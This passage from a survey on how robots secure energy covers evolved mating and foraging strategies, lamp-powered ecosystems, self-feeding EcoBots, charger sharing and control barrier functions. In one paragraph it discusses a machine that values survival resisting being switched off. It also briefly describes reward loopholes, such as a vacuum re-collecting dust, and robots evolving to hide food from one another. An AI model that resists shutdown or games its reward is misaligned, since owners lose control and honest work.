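A robot with a job could use the same method, with its task reward in place of r₁ and battery capture as a constraint. The Cyber Rodents had no job, so the experiments didn't test this. Unlike a bonus, the constraint would stop rewarding captures once the robot had enough packs to satisfy it, so the robot would gain nothing by collecting more when it could be working.

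A threshold is also easier to choose than a weight, because it has a physical meaning. If a pack holds enough charge for 100 steps, the robot needs one pack per 100 steps, so the threshold should be at least 0.01 captures per step. At 0.02, the robot would have to collect twice the energy it can use. To choose a weight, the designer would have to decide how much work a captured pack is worth.

The threshold still has to be chosen well. Uchibe and Doya found that the thresholds strongly affected what their simulated arm learned, and they hoped to develop a way to adjust them during learning. Constraining an average also doesn't guarantee that a robot stays charged. It could capture ten packs in quick succession, fill its battery with the first few, and then run flat during a long search for the next, while its average stayed above 0.01.

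### Foragers and trackers

The group's most detailed results on the choice between energy and mating come from a later simulation study, *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014). Four simulated Cyber Rodents moved around a 2.5 by 2.5 metre arena containing 4 to 16 battery packs. Each robot hosted 20 control programs. A life lasted 1,200 steps (288 seconds) unless the energy ran out first. A captured pack vanished and reappeared at a random location, so a robot couldn't earn reward by repeatedly capturing the same pack on the spot.

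The robots earned +1 for each captured pack, +1 for each successful mating and 0 otherwise. From these rewards they learned how to reach a pack and how to approach a partner, starting from scratch in every generation. Inherited potential-based shaping rewards sped up the learning. The choice between the two activities belonged to a separate network with only five inputs:

output = w₁ + w₂E + w₃b + w₄t + w₅f

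Here E is the state of charge, and *b*, *t* and *f* measure how close the robot is to the nearest battery pack and to the nearest tail-lamp and face of another robot. The robot used its mating behavior when the output was above zero and foraged otherwise. It inherited the five weights, which stayed fixed for life. For example, if w₂ is 2 and the other terms add up to −0.8, the robot mates when its charge is above 40 percent and forages below that.

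Two robots had to face each other to mate, because their infrared ports were at the front. A robot's chance of producing offspring rose in proportion to its charge, so it could have more offspring either by mating more often or by mating with a fuller battery. After a successful mating, a robot couldn't mate again until it had captured a battery pack or some time had passed, so even a fully charged robot had a reason to capture another pack.

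#### Two ways to live

Elfwing and Doya ran 70 experiments of 1,000 generations each. By the end, nearly all the robots went for a battery pack when they saw only a pack, and nearly all tried to mate when they saw only another robot's face. They differed when they saw both a pack and the tail-lamp of a robot facing away. *Foragers* went for the pack, while *trackers*, if they had enough charge, followed the other robot and waited for it to turn round.

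Most populations consisted mainly of one type, but nine were mixed, with distinct groups of both. At four of the seven pack densities, a mixed population had the most offspring. The table describes the two types in the clearest example of a mixed population.

| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Median charge above which the robot waits for a mate | 100% (never waits) | 40% |
| Share of life spent foraging | 77.5% | 57.6% |
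| Share of life spent waiting for a mate | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| Average charge when mating | 81% | 77% |

The trackers spent far less time gathering energy than the foragers did, but had only slightly less charge when they mated. A robot's number of offspring was close to its number of matings multiplied by the sum of its own and its partner's charge. When all the robots were foragers, each mated about 10 times, which gives 10 × (0.81 + 0.81), or about 16 offspring. When all were trackers, each mated about 13 times and had about 20 offspring, so the time they spent waiting led to more offspring overall.

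A forager among trackers did better still. The trackers adjusted their paths to meet it, so it mated almost 13 times without waiting for anyone and kept its fuller battery. Elfwing and Doya compare this to cheating, since the forager benefits from other robots' waiting. As foragers became more common, they found fewer robots waiting for them and lost the advantage. The two types had equal numbers of offspring when foragers made up about a quarter of the population, or one robot in each group of four. If the share of foragers rose or fell from there, selection would push it back.

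The figure of a quarter is approximate. In the final generation of the evolved population, only 10 of the 80 programs were foragers. The trackers had begun to split into two groups, which waited above median charges of about 22 percent and about 48 percent. When Elfwing and Doya tested the groups separately, foragers were stable at about 31 percent of a population shared with the more patient trackers, and at about 12.5 percent with the less patient ones. All three types could also coexist. The differences in offspring near these points were small, so chance could easily shift the mix.

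The coexistence also depended on how genes passed from parents to offspring. The five network weights came first in a list of 51 numbers, and an offspring had less than a 1 percent chance of inheriting a mixture of its parents' weights. More frequent mixing might have blended the two types into one.

#### One reward, several thresholds

All these robots earned the same +1 for a battery pack and operated under the same rules, but they went for energy at very different states of charge. If a forager and a tracker both have 60 percent charge and see a battery pack and another robot's tail-lamp, the forager drives to the pack and the tracker waits. Both learned from the reward how to capture packs, but selection on the network's weights determined when they did it.

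A designer can calculate the best recharge threshold for Wawerla and Vaughan's solitary robot. For the Cyber Rodents, the best threshold depended on what the other robots did, because their behavior changed the value of waiting for a mate. A quarter of the robots never waited for a mate, which a designer could not have predicted from the reward formula.

More surprisingly, Elfwing and Doya found no effect of energy supply on which strategies evolved, even when one arena had four times as many battery packs as another. One might expect scarcer packs to make robots more cautious about their charge. With more packs, robots had more charge when they mated and so left more offspring, whichever strategy they followed.

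*Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) later described foragers as robots that mate only after they are fully charged, which makes them sound more cautious than they were. Foragers mated at any charge level, 81 percent on average, if they met another robot face to face with no battery pack in view, but they did not wait for a chance to mate.

### Survival first, human tasks afterwards

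Doya and Taniguchi drew on the Cyber Rodents to argue that designers who want flexible machines should first let them acquire the ability to survive and reproduce, and give them human tasks later. A physical robot would start with inborn behaviors and simple rewards for finding energy, avoiding danger and reproducing. It would then explore, guided by intrinsic rewards, and build a model of the world and of other agents. People who wanted it to do a task would then add a *social reward*, much as they do when they train animals or educate children.

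Doya and Taniguchi start their argument from the usual way of building AI, in which a person defines the problem, collects the data and chooses the learning method. A system that does well on many tests may still be just a collection of specialists. Animals find their own goals and keep learning, abilities that evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce. Doya and Taniguchi concede that their route is a long way round for a well-defined task and "may appear like a daydream", but they expect shortcuts, because robots can copy learned behavior directly from one another and designers can start from what is already known to work.

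They also call it the most certain way to build autonomous agents with human-level flexibility. That claim looks weaker than it did in 2019, because language models have since learned to handle a very wide range of tasks from human text and further training, without first learning to survive. The claim may still hold for robots that must look after themselves in unfamiliar places, where skills such as finding energy and avoiding damage would be useful for almost any job.

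#### What an owner would get

The main difficulty for a robot's owner is that this scheme puts survival first, while the owner cares about it only indirectly. If a robot vacuum already values its charge, the reward for cleaning has to compete with that. As with a reward for battery level, the robot might never leave its charger unless the cleaning reward was large enough, so the designer would still have to choose how to weight the two.

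Reproduction fits an owner's interests even less well. The trackers spent more than a fifth of their lives waiting for a mate. Waiting helped them reproduce, which is what they were selected for, but an owner would consider that time wasted.

Doya's early account suggests one way to bring the two interests together. He wrote that robots would need something like emotions only if they learned with great autonomy and their performance affected both whether people switched them off and whether people kept producing their kind. For software, Doya and Taniguchi define survival as continuing to be used. If an owner kept only machines that worked well, a machine would have to work well to survive. It would then benefit from good work, but also from anything else that kept it switched on. Omohundro's chess player had a reason to avoid being turned off only because staying on let it play more chess.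 A machine that valued survival for its own sake would have a reason to avoid being turned off even after its owner had no more work for it.

Doya and Taniguchi suggest that giving machines a basis in survival could make them easier to control, because designers might not have to program common sense, such as not destroying oneself and not doing things that others hate. The first part is plausible, since a robot that already keeps itself charged doesn't need a new rule about its battery for every task. The second requires that others be able to penalize the robot for what it does. The foragers took advantage of other robots that waited, and had as many offspring as those robots did. They did little harm at that share of the population, but selection for survival and reproduction did not make them do their part of the waiting.

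*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) reviews earlier work, including the Cyber Rodents, and objects that nearly all of it used hand-made reward functions, which do not guarantee that a robot will learn to survive. Elfwing and Doya's results give this objection some support. Even late in evolution, a few of their robots never captured a battery pack or mated, usually because they got stuck in a corner and didn't learn to get out. These robots never received the +1 reward for capturing a pack, so it couldn't help them learn.

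### Smartphone robots and newer simulations

Doya's group, now at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), later built a second kind of self-recharging robot around a smartphone, which supplied the computer and many of the sensors. OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group* page describes two-wheeled robots that can stand up and balance. They recharge at wireless charging bases instead of capturing battery packs, and copy their genes by showing each other QR codes on their screens. The group is redesigning the hardware to be more reliable and manage energy more efficiently.

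The research on rewards has continued mainly in simulation. In the Cyber Rodent experiments, the designers fixed the basic reward for capturing a battery pack, and evolution adjusted the additional rewards that helped a robot learn. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), Kanagawa and Doya let the rewards for food and movement evolve too. Each simulated agent inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function and learns to maximize it. Agents die of hunger or old age, so a reward function lasts only if the agents that learn from it live long enough to reproduce. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) extends this approach to populations of prey and predators.

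This research still aims to explain where rewards come from and has not extended to robots that do a job for an owner. It is also a small part of the group's work. OIST (2025) lists Kanagawa and Doya's paper among the group's publications for the 2024 financial year, most of which cover other subjects, such as the role of serotonin in mice and the analysis of brain scans.

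## Robots that must earn, gather or share their energy

The Cyber Rodents searched for battery packs but did no useful work for people. A designer can instead set up a robot's environment so that energy becomes available only when the robot works. If this works, a robot that keeps its battery charged also does its job, and the designer doesn't have to balance a reward for charging against a reward for working. Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels, and David McFarland, an Oxford biologist who studied animal behavior, built such an environment in the 1990s.

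### Lamps that drained the charger

Steels and McFarland began around 1990 by rebuilding Walter's tortoises with Lego bodies and digital electronics. In *Intelligence with Representation*, Steels describes robots that wandered around an arena, monitored their batteries and drove toward a light on the charging station. They usually hit the side of the station first, backed off, and slid in after a try or two.

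These robots could keep running forever by staying in the charging station, so they had no reason to leave it. Steels and McFarland therefore added boxes containing lamps that drew on the same energy supply as the station. The longer a robot stayed in the station, the less energy there was for it. When it pushed against a box, the lamp dimmed and more energy flowed to the station for the next recharge. The lamps recovered after a while. Steels (1995), in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems*, adds that when every lamp was at full strength, too little energy remained for recharging.

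In an invented example, 16 units of energy enter the arena each minute. Five lamps take 3 units each, which leaves 1 for the station. A robot standing in the station uses 2 units per minute, so its battery slowly runs down even there. Pushing a lamp until it goes out uses an extra 4 units, and the lamp stays out for five minutes. During that time the station receives the 15 units the lamp would have used, so a robot that collects them all makes a net gain of 11 units from the push. The real arena was harsher, because Steels set it up so that one robot could not survive alone.

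One part of the robots' program steered them toward the infrared light from the boxes, and another made them back away from anything they touched. A robot therefore drove into a box, retreated, turned toward the light and hit the box again until the lamp dimmed, although nobody had programmed it to push. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* points out that the number of knocks adjusted automatically to the strength of the lamp, and describes the lamps as a kind of working task "paid in energy".

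An internal variable controlled when a robot looked for the charger. It rose as the battery ran down and made the robot respond more strongly to the charger's light, much as the energy deficit does in McFarland and Spier's cue-deficit rule. A robot on its way to the charger could still push a box it passed.

### What the energy level measured

Steels wanted the robots to learn how much to push. He considered it impossible to calculate the best charging time in the Brussels arena, because nobody could predict how the batteries would behave or how long a robot would take to reach the station. Wawerla and Vaughan later calculated the best charging time for their own robot.

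He gave each robot a "work" parameter, which set how strongly it was drawn to the boxes, and a rule for adjusting it. If the robot's battery was full and the station still had energy left, it lowered the parameter slightly. If there was too little energy to recharge, it raised the parameter. Over many cycles, the robot came to do about as much work as its energy supply required.

With two robots, the rule sometimes led to an equal split of the work, but sometimes one robot ended up doing twice as much as the other. Steels attributed the uneven split to a feedback loop. If robot A works a little less, robot B finds less energy at the station and works more. This leaves more energy for A, which then works even less. The loop has a limit, because if B had to do too much, it would run out of energy, and then so would A.

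The rule could not correct the imbalance because the energy at the station depended on the combined work of both robots. If the two must dim 12 lamps an hour between them, both can fill their batteries whether each dims 6 or one dims 8 and the other 4, so neither robot's battery reading would lead it to change its share.

Other experiments used the same kind of ecosystem to test whether robots could learn the connection between lamps and charge. In *Discovering the competitors* (Steels, 1996), the program generated and tested variations in a robot's behavior, and the robot had to discover that its survival depended on fighting the lamps. Andreas Birk, who worked in the same laboratory, used reinforcement instead, with survivability as the measure of value. His robots learned to fight off the competing lamps.

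Birk (1997), in *Robot Learning and Self-Sufficiency*, examined what a robot's energy level can show about its performance. For a robot alone in such an arena, the level can be quite informative. It falls if the robot pushes too little, because the station runs short of energy, and also if it pushes too long, because pushing uses charge. This one measure therefore reflects both mistakes, and nobody has to judge each push. However, the benefit of a push appears late, because the robot collects the energy from it only at its next recharge.

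But an owner's goal is different from survival. Under Steels's rule, a robot with energy to spare does less work in the next cycle, whereas an owner who wanted the lamps dimmed would prefer it to spend the surplus dimming more of them. Two robots that can both keep themselves charged indefinitely rank equally on survivability, even if one does four times as much work as the other.

### When energy is a fair measure of work

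An owner could try to close this gap by adjusting how much energy the work brings in. For example, a robot vacuum's dock could weigh the dust the vacuum delivers and give it charge in proportion. Suppose 60 grams of dust settle on the floor each day, and the vacuum uses 120 units of charge a day. At 2 units per gram, it has to collect all the dust to break even. At 3 units per gram, 40 grams are enough, and a vacuum designed only to keep its battery charged can leave the rest on the floor. At 1 unit per gram, its battery runs flat even if it collects all the dust.

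The designer of this vacuum has to choose an exchange rate between dust and energy instead of a weight for an energy reward. The right rate changes with circumstances. If the owner gets a dog and the dust doubles, the vacuum can stay charged while leaving half the dust behind. As the battery ages and charging wastes more energy, the same rate may become too low.

The vacuum could also earn charge without cleaning anything, by tipping dust back onto the floor and then collecting and delivering it again. The docking bonus had a similar loophole, with points instead of real energy. The lamps in Brussels left less room for this, because a robot gained energy only by dimming a lamp, and dimming lamps was the whole job. For most jobs, the designer has to find something measurable to exchange for energy, and the robot may be able to produce it without doing what the owner wants.

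Energy income is a better measure when the material the robot must remove is also its fuel. Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* describes how the inventor Wilkinson considered feeding sugar to yeast and using the pressure of the carbon dioxide it produced to turn a robot's wheels. Plants contain sugar, so one application would be mowers and weeders that run on what they cut. Such a mower would have to cut plants to get much fuel. But if it learned only to gather as much fuel as possible, it might let the lawn grow tall before each harvest, or cut the flowers too.

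### Robots that gather their own fuel

The best-known robots of this kind are the EcoBots, developed by Ioannis Ieropoulos, John Greenman, Chris Melhuish and others at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England. They run on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons that an electrode collects. CORDIS's *Waste powers autonomous robots* reports that the team fed the robots food waste and raw materials, using an artificial digestion system, and later urine. EcoBot-III's fuel was houseflies and partially treated sewage, according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*.

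Ieropoulos counts NASA's solar-powered Mars rover Spirit among the robots that already supply their own energy. He and his colleagues wanted robots that could do the same where there is no sunlight, such as under water or in sewers.

Microbial fuel cells supply far less power than a robot's motors need. An EcoBot therefore lets charge build up in a store, moves in a short burst, and waits for the store to fill again. Its energy budget determines how much of the time it can move. If the fuel cells supply power P, the robot uses M while moving and I while waiting, and *f* is the fraction of time it moves, then over a long period

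fM + (1 − f)I = P

which gives

f = (P − I) / (M − I)

Suppose the fuel cells supply 1 milliwatt, the motors and electronics together use 100 milliwatts while the robot moves, and the electronics use 0.5 milliwatts while it waits. The robot can then move for about one second in every 200. Cutting the waiting power to 0.25 milliwatts lets it move about 50% more, but at 1 milliwatt it can't move at all. For a robot like this, the power used for sensing and computing while it waits can matter more than the efficiency of its motors.

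A robot that feeds itself has no dock to return to, so it must divide its bursts of activity between finding food and working. If a meal supplies 50 bursts and the next meal is 20 bursts away, 30 are left for the job. Toda's fungus eater faces much the same problem. If the designer rewarded only getting fuel, the robot would never use those 30 bursts for work. If the job is to get rid of waste, eating is useful in itself, but the robot needs to eat only enough for its own upkeep.

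Other groups want robots to draw energy from their surroundings because batteries are heavy. A battery that holds more energy weighs more, so the robot needs more energy to carry it. Penn Today describes a power source from James Pikul at the University of Pennsylvania that works like a battery but gets its chemical energy from the robot's environment. The University of Antwerp's *Collaborative Robot Swarms Powered by Ambient Energy (AmbientSwarms)* project, which runs from 2023 to 2027, aims to keep groups of robots running for years on harvested energy in places without a power grid.

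### Several robots and one charger

Most robots that work in groups still depend on a charger, and often have to share it. The number of robots one charger can serve depends on the fraction of time each spends charging. If a robot charges for one minute and then runs for five, it needs the charger a sixth of the time, so one charger could in principle serve six robots. If charging takes as long as running, one charger can serve only two.

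Muñoz, Sempé and Drogoul, in *Sharing a Charging Station in Collective Robotics*, found that robots can get in each other's way well before a charger reaches capacity. They tested three Pioneer robots in an L-shaped area of about 20 square metres. One minute of charging gave about five minutes of running, so the station was free roughly half the time. In their original program, a robot that needed charge kept trying until it got it, so several robots could surround the station and block it for everyone.

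Muñoz and colleagues changed the program so that a robot that couldn't see the charging station gave up and wandered for at least 15 seconds before trying again. Each robot could run up to 15 minutes on a charge and headed for the station when it had 7.5 minutes left. When the robots started with 5, 10 and 15 minutes of charge, they took turns successfully for an hour. They still faced long delays, and some had only 2 minutes of charge left when they connected.

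The robots took turns partly because they started with different amounts of charge. If all three had started with 10 minutes of charge and waited until they had 4 left, they would have needed the charger at the same moment. Recharging one took more than two minutes, so the last in line would have run out of charge. Muñoz and colleagues solved this with *opportunism*, where a robot with less than 10 minutes left recharged whenever it saw the station free. In one run, all 19 attempts to connect succeeded, but the robots worked for only 7.2 minutes at a time on average. When they were opportunistic for only the first two cycles, they began taking turns without learning a schedule or exchanging messages, and then worked for more than 10 minutes at a time.

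Charging early spreads out the demand for charging in a group, though it looks wasteful for a single robot. The best recharge threshold for one robot therefore depends on when the others charge, much as the best strategy for foragers and trackers depended on how many there were of each.

Robots can also signal how much they need the charger. Muñoz and colleagues describe a station designed by McFarland with lights that robots used to show their need honestly, so that others could stay away or go ahead. Honesty is easy to arrange when one designer programs every robot. If each robot learned only from its own battery level, it would gain by signaling an emergency every time.

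### Bringing energy to the workers

A group can avoid lines at the charger by having some robots carry energy to the others. Zebrowski (2007), in *Tanker Based Robot Recharging*, simulated a "tanker" that served worker robots in a hospital. A worker low on energy changed its identification code, which on a real robot could be a colored light, and could then stop and wait for the tanker. The workers didn't have to find the charger, which kept them simple and cheap.

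Zebrowski's tanker followed fixed priorities. It avoided obstacles first, recharged itself when its own energy was low, and only then looked for workers to help, because it couldn't help them if it was empty. It began by searching for a charging point, and noted any workers that needed energy along the way without stopping for them. Choosing the route that uses the least energy is harder. Zebrowski showed that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best route quickly as the number of workers grows, and developed an approximate method that works for large teams.

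In *Energy Replenishment Strategies for Robot Swarms* (2025), Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues compared delivery with commuting. They simulated six workers in an arena with a base at one end and a work area at the other. In the commuting version, each worker drove back to base when its energy fell below a threshold. In the delivery version, the workers stayed near the work area and received energy at an adjacent transfer area from delivery robots that charged at the base. The delivery robots could not do any work themselves. Miyauchi and colleagues varied the number of delivery robots from 1 to 12 and their energy storage from one to six times that of a worker.

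| Delivery robots | Storage of each, relative to a worker | Units of work done | Share of energy spent on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (workers commute) | – | 24,943 | 68% |
| 2 | 2× | 20,232 | 65% |
| 6 | 1× | 28,858 | 60% |
| 6 | 2× | 29,304 | 69% |
| 6 | 6× | 29,074 | 73% |
| 12 | 2× | 29,966 | 62% |

Commuting workers achieved 92.8 percent of the most work theoretically possible with that strategy. Two delivery robots were too few to keep six workers supplied, and having more than six delivery robots helped little. Delivery used energy more efficiently than commuting only when each delivery robot could store clearly more energy than a worker. Delivery also had an advantage when charging was slow, although slow charging reduced the work done under both strategies.

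The comparison favors delivery in one respect, because it always includes six workers and adds the delivery robots to them. Six delivery robots with double storage raised output by 17 percent, but also doubled the number of robots. Six more workers instead would have brought output to about 49,900 units, if all twelve could commute without crowding each other. Delivery makes more sense if workers are much more expensive than delivery robots, or if the work site has room for only a few workers.

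The amount of work fell as energy losses during transfer grew to 40 percent, rose at 50 percent and fell again from 60 percent. At 40 percent, a delivery robot started to charge a second worker but had to stop and return to base. At 50 percent, it had enough energy for one worker and then returned to base. A threshold that took account of the next transfer might have avoided the wasted attempt.

Miyauchi and colleagues tested only part of this on real machines. They used CapBots, small robots that store energy in capacitors instead of batteries and charge in about 16 seconds. A CapBot topped up while driving itself through a charging station, but the robots did not yet charge each other. With charging that fast, a robot can work about 99 percent of the time, which removes much of the reason to deliver energy to it unless the base is far away.

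### Rewarding each robot for its own battery

Zebrowski's tanker gave away energy because it was programmed to. If it had learned from a reward for its own state of charge, every unit it gave away would have lowered its reward, and the best policy would have been to stay at the charging point while the workers ran out.

The lamps in Brussels create a similar problem for robots that all do the same job. In the invented arena, pushing a lamp uses 4 units of energy and frees 15. If four robots share the freed energy equally, each gets 3.75 units, so the robot that pushed loses a quarter of a unit while the other three gain 3.75 each. If all four push once, at different lamps, each gains 11 units. But whatever the others do, each robot saves a quarter of a unit by not pushing. If they all learn not to push, the lamps stay lit and every battery runs down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's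 dilemma, and Birk and his colleague Wiernik used it to model the Brussels ecosystem and study how cooperation could develop there.

Birk's group also added a robot called the "head", a camera on a movable mount. It had much better vision than the mobile robots but couldn't leave its place to reach the charging station, so it had to cooperate with them to get energy. Such mutual need can make cooperation worthwhile even for a robot that learns only from its own battery level, as long as each side can withhold what the other needs.

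Robots rewarded individually can also learn to hide an energy source. Discover Magazine's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* describes robots evolved in an arena with "food" at one end and "poison" at the other. Each robot's score depended on how long it spent near each, and every robot could emit a blue light visible to the others. The lights of robots gathered at the food revealed its position, and within a few generations the robots evolved to conceal it. The food supplied points instead of charge, but a crowded charger would create the same incentive.

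One remedy is a team reward that includes the work done or the loss from stranded robots. A reward for the team's total charge alone would discourage a tanker from sharing, because energy is lost in the transfer. If a tanker hands over 10 units and 40 percent is lost, the worker gains 6 and the team's total falls by 4. The transfer is worthwhile only if the worker can use those 6 units for work or would otherwise be stranded.

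*Enabling Symbiosis in Multi-Robot Systems via MARL* (2025) applies team learning to simulated warehouse robots that share chargers. During training, the program had access to every robot's battery level and estimated the value of the team's actions as a whole. After training, each robot acted on its own information. On average, the robots finished their tasks in 10.7 percent less time than teams that used fixed rules or trained without the shared battery levels. They also competed less for the chargers.

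## Securing energy by rules and constraints outside the reward

An energy reward sets how much work a unit of charge is worth. If the designer sets this value wrong, the robot may idle on its charger or run out of power away from it. An energy constraint, such as "always keep enough charge to get home", doesn't require the designer to choose this value. Some ways of enforcing the constraint need only one number, while others need a model of what could happen on the way home.

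### A threshold and a docking routine

The simplest method compares the battery reading with a fixed recharge threshold. The task program controls the robot until the reading falls below the threshold, and then a docking routine takes over until the battery is full. In *Staying Alive*, Silverman, Nies and colleagues (2002) built a docking system of this kind for a Pioneer 2DX robot. Their software monitored the battery's voltage, guided a connector on the robot into a fixed station, and handled errors during docking. Without this system, someone had to take the robot out of service every few hours and plug it in.

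The threshold has to cover everything that can go wrong before the robot docks. Suppose a robot vacuum's longest trip home uses 6 percent of a full battery, its gauge can read 5 percent too high, and each docking attempt uses 1 percent. Allowing for four attempts requires a threshold of 15 percent. If docking always worked the first time, 12 percent would be enough, and the vacuum could clean a little longer on every charge.

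Battery voltage dips when the motors draw a heavy current, so a robot climbing a ramp can read its charge as lower than it is and turn back too soon. To prevent this, the program has to average the readings or wait for the dip to pass. The robot also needs a higher threshold for leaving the charger than for returning to it. If it left as soon as it passed 15 percent, it would have to return almost at once.

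A fixed recharging threshold has to leave enough energy for the longest trip to the charger, and Wawerla and Vaughan's surveying robot lost a lot of time as a result. A program with a map can set a different threshold for each place.

### The least safe charge at each place

Theile and colleagues kept their drones from running out of power in the air by restricting which grid cells they could enter. Before the flight, the program calculated how many steps a drone would need to land safely from each cell, going around no-fly zones. A drone with *b* steps of charge could enter a cell only if it could land from there within *b* − 1 steps.

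The rule prevented crashes, but some drones still got stuck in loops. Some flew back and forth over the same cells until the rule forced them home, and others repeatedly took off, landed and recharged. If a drone covers nothing new on a flight, it is in the same situation after recharging as before, so a policy with no randomness will choose the same flight again. Theile and colleagues added a fading record of the drone's recent positions to its inputs. On the training maps, this raised the mission completion rate for policies with no randomness from 95.5 to 98.9 percent.

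Counting steps works only if the robot knows where each move will take it. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model that allows for chance. Each action uses a known amount of energy and leads to one of several possible states. Some states are chargers, which fill the battery to capacity. For every state, a program can then work out the least charge that guarantees the robot will never run out:

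least charge = the minimum, over all actions, of (energy used + the highest least charge among the possible outcomes)

The formula assigns a charger a value of zero if a full battery is enough to leave it and reach a charger again. Because the formula uses the worst outcome, a one-in-a-million detour raises the minimum charge as much as a common one.

Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, give an example with a capacity of 20 units. In robot terms, a robot at a junction can reach the charger using 2 units, or use 5 units to attempt a difficult crossing, which gets it to its goal half the time. If the attempt fails, it needs 3 more units to return to the junction.

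The lowest safe charge at the junction is 2 units, but the robot needs 10 before it can attempt the crossing: 5 for the attempt, 3 to get back and 2 to reach the charger. Driving from the charger to the junction uses 1 unit, so it arrives with 19. After one failure it has 11 left and can try again. After a second failure it has 3 and must recharge. Each full battery therefore gives it two attempts and a three-in-four chance of success. It eventually reaches its goal with probability 1 and never runs flat.

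The calculation is fast even for large models because Blahoudek and colleagues keep the charge in a separate counter, and their computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. A simpler approach would treat "at the junction with 11 units" and "at the junction with 10 units" as separate states, so a battery with 1,000 levels would make the model about 1,000 times larger. The separate counter relies on the assumption that every visit to a charger fills the battery instantly. The model is therefore a poor fit for a robot that spends hours charging or does better to leave with a quarter of a charge.

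The guarantee also depends on the designer's numbers being accurate. If the crossing actually uses 6 units instead of 5, a robot that tries it with 10 units and fails will run out one unit short of the charger. The robot can also take a long time to reach the goal, because the basic method looks only for a strategy that is sure to get there eventually. Blahoudek and colleagues added two heuristics to shorten the average time.

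### Barriers around the task command

A threshold switches the robot abruptly from work to docking. Control barrier functions adjust the task command gradually, and only as far as the energy constraint requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write the constraint as

h = E − E_min − ρ(p) ≥ 0

where E is the energy in the battery, E_min is a reserve and ρ(p) is the energy the robot needs to reach a charger from its position *p*. The quantity *h* is therefore the robot's spare energy. In its simplest form, the barrier limits how fast *h* can fall:

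dh/dt ≥ −αh

The less spare energy the robot has, the more slowly it may use it, and *h* may not fall below zero. The constant α sets how long the robot can put off recharging. Many times a second, the controller takes the command û issued by the task program and finds the closest command *u* that satisfies the inequality.

As an invented example, take a robot on a straight track with a charger at one end. It uses 1 unit of energy per second whatever it does, and its top speed is 1 metre per second, so it needs 1 unit per metre to get home. Let E_min be 10 units and α be 0.1 per second. If the robot is *x* metres from the charger and drives away from it at speed *u*, then h = E − 10 − x, and *h* falls by 1 + u every second. The barrier therefore requires

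u ≤ 0.1h − 1

Suppose the task program wants the robot to drive away from the charger at full speed. The table gives its response 25 metres out.

| Charge | Spare energy *h* | Highest speed allowed away from the charger | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 30 | 2 m/s | Drives away at 1 m/s, as commanded |
| 50 | 15 | 0.5 m/s | Drives away at half speed |
| 45 | 10 | 0 | Stops |
| 40 | 5 | −0.5 m/s | Heads home at half speed |
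| 35 | 0 | −1 m/s | Heads home at full speed and arrives with 10 units |

If this robot sets out with 80 units, it turns back after about 28 metres, although it could have gone 35 and still got home with its reserve. Raising α to 1 moves the turning point to about 34 metres. The robot then gets more work done, but it has to reverse almost instantly at the end, which a heavy machine can't do.

Ames and colleagues require the controller to meet the conditions on energy and collisions, but let it fall short on the task, at a penalty, when the task conflicts with them. They tested this with six wheeled robots that monitored an area for longer than their simulated batteries lasted, while two other robots drove around as obstacles.

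Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, used real batteries. Seven small robots spread out over a 4.5 by 3.5 metre test floor with wireless chargers along one edge, and the measured charge of all seven stayed within its limits. The battery model helped by assuming that the motors always drew their maximum power, so the real batteries drained more slowly than predicted. But whenever robots left to charge, the team covered the floor less well than it would have with unlimited energy.

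A barrier depends only on the present moment, so it can't be used to plan a charging session. On its own, it would let a robot leave the charger with barely enough energy for a short outing. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore added a second, softer goal of filling the battery, with a weight that rises once the robot has started to charge. When they removed this goal in a simulation, the robot visited the charger more often and strayed further from its task command over the whole run. Somebody again has to choose this weight, but a bad choice wastes time without endangering the battery.

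Egerstedt, Pauli and colleagues (2018) set out the philosophy behind this approach in *Robot ecology*. They borrow from the study of how organisms depend on their habitats, and express what a robot needs to survive as a set of barriers. Egerstedt develops the idea at book length in *Robot Ecology: Constraint-Based Design for Long-Duration Autonomy*. In *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (2018), Notomista and Egerstedt argue that controllers built around a goal may be poorly suited to long deployments because conditions change. Doya and Taniguchi also started from survival, but they wanted robots to find it rewarding, whereas a robot constrained by barriers gains nothing from charge it doesn't need.

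Barriers depend on a model too. If someone closes a door on the robot's route home, ρ(p) jumps, and *h* may drop below zero with no command able to bring *h* back up in time. A barrier also can't move a robot that has broken down. *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022) reports a simulation of six robots in which five stayed above their minimum energy, while the sixth failed away from its charging station and ran down.

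### Checking the whole trip home

For a drone with momentum, ρ(p) is hard to write as a formula, but a program can simulate the trip instead. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a filter that repeatedly plans a path that follows the mission briefly and then returns to the charger. If the battery would last the whole path, the robot commits to it. If not, the robot continues on the last path it committed to, which has already been checked and ends at the charger.

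Naveed, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *meSch*, extended this filter to several drones that share one charger on a moving ground vehicle. The program can't know exactly where the vehicle will be when a drone arrives, so it calculates an area that should contain the vehicle with 95 percent probability and reserves enough energy for the drone to reach the far edge.

It also keeps the drones from arriving together. It ranks them by remaining flight time, and the drone *k* places behind the first must have

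remaining time > time to reach the charger + time until the next check + k × time per charging session

If any drone fails this test, the first one goes to charge early. Suppose a drone needs 60 seconds to reach the charger, the program checks every 10 seconds, and each session takes 200 seconds. The second drone then needs more than 270 seconds of flight time and the third more than 470. If the three have 150, 400 and 450 seconds left, the third fails, so the first must leave now, even though its battery would let it work for over a minute longer. The opportunistic robots that Muñoz and colleagues tested also avoided a queue by charging early, but without a central schedule.

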